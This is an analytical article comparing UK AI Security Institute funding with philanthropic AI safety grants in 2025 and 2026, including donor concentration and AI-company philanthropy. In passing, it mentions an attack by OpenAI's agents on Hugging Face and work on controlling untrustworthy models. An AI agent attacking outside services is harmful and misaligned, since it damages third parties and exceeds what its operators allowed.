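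Timing is a bigger problem because the Challenge Fund is closed and the Alignment Project has no second round. For most of 2026, a researcher with a new idea could apply to several donors but apparently not to AISI.

Donors also fund policy work and training, which don't help a scientist looking for research money. Excluding Coefficient Giving's non-technical grants cuts the philanthropic total for 2025 to about $320 million (£239 million), and AISI's £3.5 million equals 1.5 per cent of that. Coefficient Giving's technical grants alone came to $157 million, and AISI's sum equals only 3 per cent of that. For a think tank or a training course, the full total is the right comparison, because AISI's programmes offer them very little.

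The £120 million could change this comparison more than the others, but only if AISI awarded much of it as grants. If AISI used all of it for grants over three years, it would award £40 million a year, about 3 per cent of philanthropic giving in 2026. HM Treasury intends the money for testing, research and technical standards, so AISI will probably award much less.

### How much of the alignment money is public?

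The Alignment Project's £27 million (about $36 million) is three times the $12 million that Transformer estimated Open Philanthropy spent on technical alignment and oversight in 2024. But the donor was giving much more by the time AISI named the project's grant winners.

Coefficient Giving has not published an alignment figure for 2025. In 2024, alignment and oversight made up about a quarter of its $46 million for technical research. If the proportion stayed the same, about $41 million of its $157 million for 2025 went to alignment, and the Alignment Project was worth almost nine-tenths of that. That proportion is a guess, and if alignment took half of the technical money, the Alignment Project was worth a little under half of Coefficient Giving's alignment grants.

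The most serious problem with the comparison is that the £27 million is not all public money, so some donors' contributions are counted as both public and philanthropic funding. AISI's own share is probably about £8.5 million ($11 million), equal to 28 per cent of Coefficient Giving's estimated alignment grants in 2025.

The table's 2023 figure also counts some money twice, because the Long-Term Future Fund received $3.1 million from Open Philanthropy that year. Manifund's *Trace* database lists AISI among its sources, so adding AISI's awards to its total would probably count some money twice.

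In 2026, Coefficient Giving granted $160 million to Irving's new organisation, Resolution. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is certain and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. At the 2026 exchange rate, $160 million is £119 million, almost exactly what the Treasury added for all of AISI's work. AISI's own contribution to the Alignment Project is equal to 7 per cent of the grant.

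The next table shows all three comparisons. The last column uses AISI's likely 2027 budget of £90 million and assumes that AISI spends a tenth of it on grants, all for alignment, and that philanthropic giving stays at its 2026 level.

| AISI's money as a share of donors' | 2025 | 2026 | With the extra £120m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole budget against all grants | 17% | 4% | 6.5% |
| AISI's grants against all grants | 0.9% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
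| AISI's alignment grants against Coefficient Giving's | 28% | 7% at most | 8% at most |

The alignment row uses the same £8.5 million for 2025 and 2026 because the fund spans both years. For 2026 and the last column, the only donor funding it includes is the Resolution grant, so the true shares are lower.

AISI's grants fall slightly in the last column, from the £11 million it probably awarded in 2026 to £9 million. An increase in AISI's budget does not necessarily increase its funding for outside researchers.

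### Dependence on donors linked to effective altruism

Many people in AI safety think the field relies too heavily on a few donors with ties to effective altruism, including Coefficient Giving. In its 2025 article, Coefficient Giving called itself and Good Ventures, its main funding partner, "a concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy. It wanted other funders to correct its blind spots. Many of its grantees also want less than half of their money to come from any one source, so a dollar from another funder can let them accept another dollar from Good Ventures.

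The source of money matters most in policy. Coefficient Giving says a group working on European policy benefits from recognisably European funders. Probably more than 20 think tanks outside the United States don't want to seem influenced by an American organisation, according to *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Ties to effective altruism have also become a political liability. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reported that the Trump administration had attacked the movement for promoting AI "doom".

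The UK institute is a source of AI safety funding outside effective altruism, but early comparisons suggested it would add only a little. A commenter on McAleese's post compared the Taskforce with philanthropic donors for 2024 and counted $20 million for it, because nobody had said how many years its £100 million covered. That was 11 per cent of the commenter's total of $189 million. AISI's 2024 budget was about $73 million, which raises the public share to 30 per cent.

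The table supports the optimists for those years. Coefficient Giving's share of the money in 2024 is 67 per cent without AISI's budget and 52 per cent with it. Including AISI lowers the donor's share by 10 percentage points in 2025 but by only two in 2026, from 54 to 52 per cent. State money therefore made the field as a whole less dependent on its largest donor, but this effect has nearly disappeared.

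Researchers outside AISI barely benefited even in the good years, because AISI spent almost all of its money in-house. Including only AISI's grants in the total lowers Coefficient Giving's 2026 share by less than half a percentage point. McAleese wrote that donors linked to effective altruism funded most of the academic AI safety groups he listed. AISI's systemic grants went mainly to universities and may have given some academics another source of funding, but £3.5 million across 20 projects could not have changed the general pattern.

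Public programmes sometimes rely on the same philanthropic donors. Of the $20 million that the National Science Foundation announced for 2023 and 2024, $5 million came from Open Philanthropy. The Alignment Project also needed outside money. Irving said in a series of posts that about 100 of its applications were "very promising" and that AISI was £13 million to £17 million short of the amount needed to fund them. OpenAI's contribution later filled part of that gap.

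The dependence extends to people and ideas. Coefficient Giving paid for BlueDot Impact's courses, whose former students include AISI staff, and for Redwood Research's early work on controlling untrustworthy models, a subject AISI now works on too. In its 2025 article, Coefficient Giving welcomed Longview and the Tactical Opportunities fund as independent sources of money, but mentioned AISI only as an employer of people and a user of research it had supported. When Irving left AISI, his new organisation, Resolution, started with Coefficient Giving as its only funder, though it wants to raise money from a mixture of sources later.

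Philanthropy is becoming less concentrated, but the new money comes mostly from AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation's expected $250 million is 13 per cent of the combined total for 2026, three times AISI's share. Anthropic has pledged 5 per cent of its shares to charity and its seven co-founders plan to give away 80 per cent of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Stan (2026) noted in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, which helped investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, relies on Coefficient Giving's money, and that the next wave of such funding depends on stock market listings. An organisation that wants to criticise AI companies may find it more awkward to take money from their founders than from Moskovitz.

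Public money is the main alternative to both, and it could matter much more if the AI boom ended. Chen asked how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80 per cent of their value within two years, and one commenter thought the chance was probably above 10 per cent. If philanthropic giving fell by 80 per cent from its 2026 level, donors would give about £276 million a year, and AISI's £90 million would be about a third of that. This assumes the Treasury would keep AISI's budget unchanged, which is far from certain if the crash also badly damaged the rest of the economy.
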